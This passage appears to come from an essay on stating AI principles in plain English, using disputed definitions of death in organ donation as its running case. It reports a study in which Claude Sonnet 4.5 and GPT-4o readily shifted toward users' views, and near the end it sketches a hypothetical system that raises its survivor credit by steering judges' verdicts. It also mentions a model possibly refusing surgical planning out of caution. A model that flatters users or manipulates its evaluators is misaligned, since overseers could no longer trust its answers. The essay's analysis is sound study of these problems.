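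The example assumes the worst kind of mistake. Real errors may be mild, and a planner that considers only treatments doctors already use will rarely encounter a strange error. But language models make mistakes that a search could find. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, point out that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's response, and that nobody yet knows how to reason about why this happens.

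Barnett replies that it is unreasonable to demand better moral judgement from a machine than from a human. That may be a fair reply to the earlier writings he discusses, but a human judge who had to rate 10,000 plans from a very inventive planner would be unsafe too, for the same reason. If so, a judge with human-level understanding is useful mainly when something also limits how hard the planner searches. Barnett's restatement a year later is easier to defend. He claimed only that the old picture of machines rigidly pursuing misspecified goals doesn't fit the behaviour of current language models.

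### Principles in ordinary English

Developers now rely on models' knowledge of ordinary words when they state how models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec state principles in English, and the companies train their models to interpret and follow them. A developer can write "do not help anyone cause a death" without defining "death", just as a hospital can give a new nurse the same instruction.

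Suppose a transplant surgeon asks a model to help plan normothermic regional perfusion, including where to clamp the arteries to the donor's head. If the model uses the technical meaning of "death", the donor is already dead because his doctors have declared him so, and the principle doesn't apply. If it uses the ordinary meaning, a man whose heart is about to beat again may not be dead yet, and clamping the arteries may help to kill him. A model instructed to be cautious in doubtful cases might refuse to help. Two companies could therefore publish the same sentence and get different behaviour from their models.

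Courts have dealt with this problem for centuries, and developers could borrow some of their methods. One is to publish rules of interpretation, for instance that medical terms have the meaning doctors give them, or that the purpose of a principle overrides its wording. Such rules would make models more predictable in many cases. But if the purpose of the principle is to protect living people, the model still has to know whether the donor is alive before it can apply that purpose.

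Another method is to collect decided cases. People who can't agree on a definition may still agree on verdicts, like the neurologists who follow the same procedure for different reasons. The hard part is deciding which past case a new one resembles. Suppose the collection lists the first of the two donors at 12:25, whose team planned to do nothing, as dead. The second donor's body is in the same condition, but that team had a pump ready, which is a decisive difference if permanence matters. Someone has to decide that case too, but once the decision is in the collection, the next model's answer doesn't have to be a guess.

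A developer could find many of the unclear passages by having several models apply the text to the same cases and counting how often their answers differ. Frequent disagreement would suggest that the text needs more work or that some models applied it incorrectly. Agreement would be less informative, because models with similar training data may make the same mistake.

### Agreeing on concepts before values

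If a model and its developers understand a principle differently, correcting the model's values won't help. Rane and colleagues illustrate this with young children, who think there is more juice after it is poured from a wide glass into a narrow one. An adult and a child might both want everybody to get the same amount and still quarrel over the glasses, because the child doesn't yet have the adult's concept of volume.

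The dispute over Jahi McMath was partly like this. Her doctors and her family could have agreed that hospitals should not withdraw treatment from a living girl and still disagreed about what to do. But no demonstration like pouring the juice back could have settled their dispute, because the child's mistake is about a quantity, and some of their disagreement was about which facts about Jahi mattered.

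Rane and colleagues want people and AI systems to communicate as well as people do with each other. They think interaction matters as much as training, because people discover misunderstandings in conversation and adjust. Conversation also offers a way to work on the concept of death even though it may be inseparable from values. A doctor and an AI system can discuss what matters before they fully agree on the concept, by comparing their verdicts on particular patients and asking each other why they differ.

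Hewitt and colleagues doubt that existing words are good enough for such conversations. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, even when they appear to share a concept. For example, researchers found a unit inside a language model that correlated fairly well with whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues think the familiar name encouraged people to assume that the machine's concept was the human one. A new name, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", would remind people to check whether the two concepts match.

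Hewitt and colleagues propose teaching machines new words for human concepts. Engineers add a word to a model's vocabulary and adjust only the numbers that represent it, using examples of responses that people prefer. Hewitt and colleagues created words that controlled the length and variety of a model's responses. This shows that the method can work, but response length is easier to measure than a concept such as death, and less open to dispute.

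One objection is that people can already explain any concept in a longer phrase. Hewitt and colleagues reply that describing a house every time one wanted to mention it would be tedious, and that short words combine easily into others, such as "houseboat". For death, the objection has some force because doctors already have adequate phrases for the loss of circulation, of all brain functions and of consciousness. Separate short words might still prevent confusion like that in Brian's remarks about his brother, but a hospital would have to tell its machine which condition to prevent.

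### Whose judgement counts

Deferring to human judgement is simplest when there is one human. With several, whether a patient counts as dead can depend even on how their answers are combined. Suppose three doctors consider a woman on a ventilator whose heart is beating. One thinks that her whole brain has stopped working and that this is death. Another agrees about her brain but thinks that a body with circulating blood is alive. The third accepts the whole-brain standard but believes that her hypothalamus still works.

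| | Have all her brain functions stopped? | Is the loss of all brain functions death? | Is she dead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Doctor 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each doctor's answers are consistent. A system that asks the doctors whether the woman is dead will treat her as alive, while one that asks about the facts and the standard separately, then draws the conclusion itself, will treat her as dead. Better brain scans could resolve this conflict by showing whether Doctor 3 is right, but similar conflicts can arise when people disagree about both the facts and the concept.

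Reflection may reduce the disagreement, but people's present judgements can conflict with the ones they would reach after reflection. Suppose every relative of a permanently unconscious patient says that she is alive, but it can be reliably predicted that they would all call her dead after 50 years of study. A system that followed the prediction would let her die against her relatives' wishes, while one that followed their present view would ignore the better-informed judgement that indirect specification was supposed to capture. A cautious hospital could withdraw treatment only when both judgements agreed that a patient was dead, but it would then sometimes treat patients who were already dead.

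The system can also influence the people it asks. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue that assistants trained on human ratings learn to agree with whoever is talking to them. A model may express many views across its conversations while each user hears mostly her own. They tested models on questions about contested values, with 198 trials of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 of GPT-4o. Both models readily shifted towards the user's view and scored poorly on revising their position for good reasons rather than under pressure. The samples are small and newer models may behave differently, but other research they cite also finds a tendency to agree with users in models from several developers.

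If a model behaves in this way, its answer about whether a patient has died depends on the user as well as the patient. It will agree with a doctor who says that a brain-dead girl has died and with the girl's mother, who says that she is alive, and neither will learn why the other disagrees. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend that models indicate when a view is one of several reasonable ones, and change position only in response to evidence, arguments or values that they had not considered. They acknowledge that somebody has to decide what counts as a good reason, and that this person's views may influence the scoring.

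A system that earns credit for survivors has a reason to influence people's judgements of who is alive, rather than only agree with them. Suppose 10 of its 100 patients have a disputed status, and the judges call such patients alive 30% of the time. On average, they count 3 of the 10 as survivors. If the system learns to mention warm skin and a steady heartbeat first, and the judges then say "alive" 60% of the time, the average rises to 6 although no patient's condition has changed.

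A hospital can prevent the crudest forms of this influence by fixing the wording of the question, having someone other than the system ask it, and giving the system no credit for disputed patients. Christiano's simulated judge would be harder to influence, but nobody can consult her. Gradual influence is harder to prevent. If people spend years learning about brain death from assistants that agree with them, a later system that defers to their judgement will be deferring partly to what earlier systems told them.
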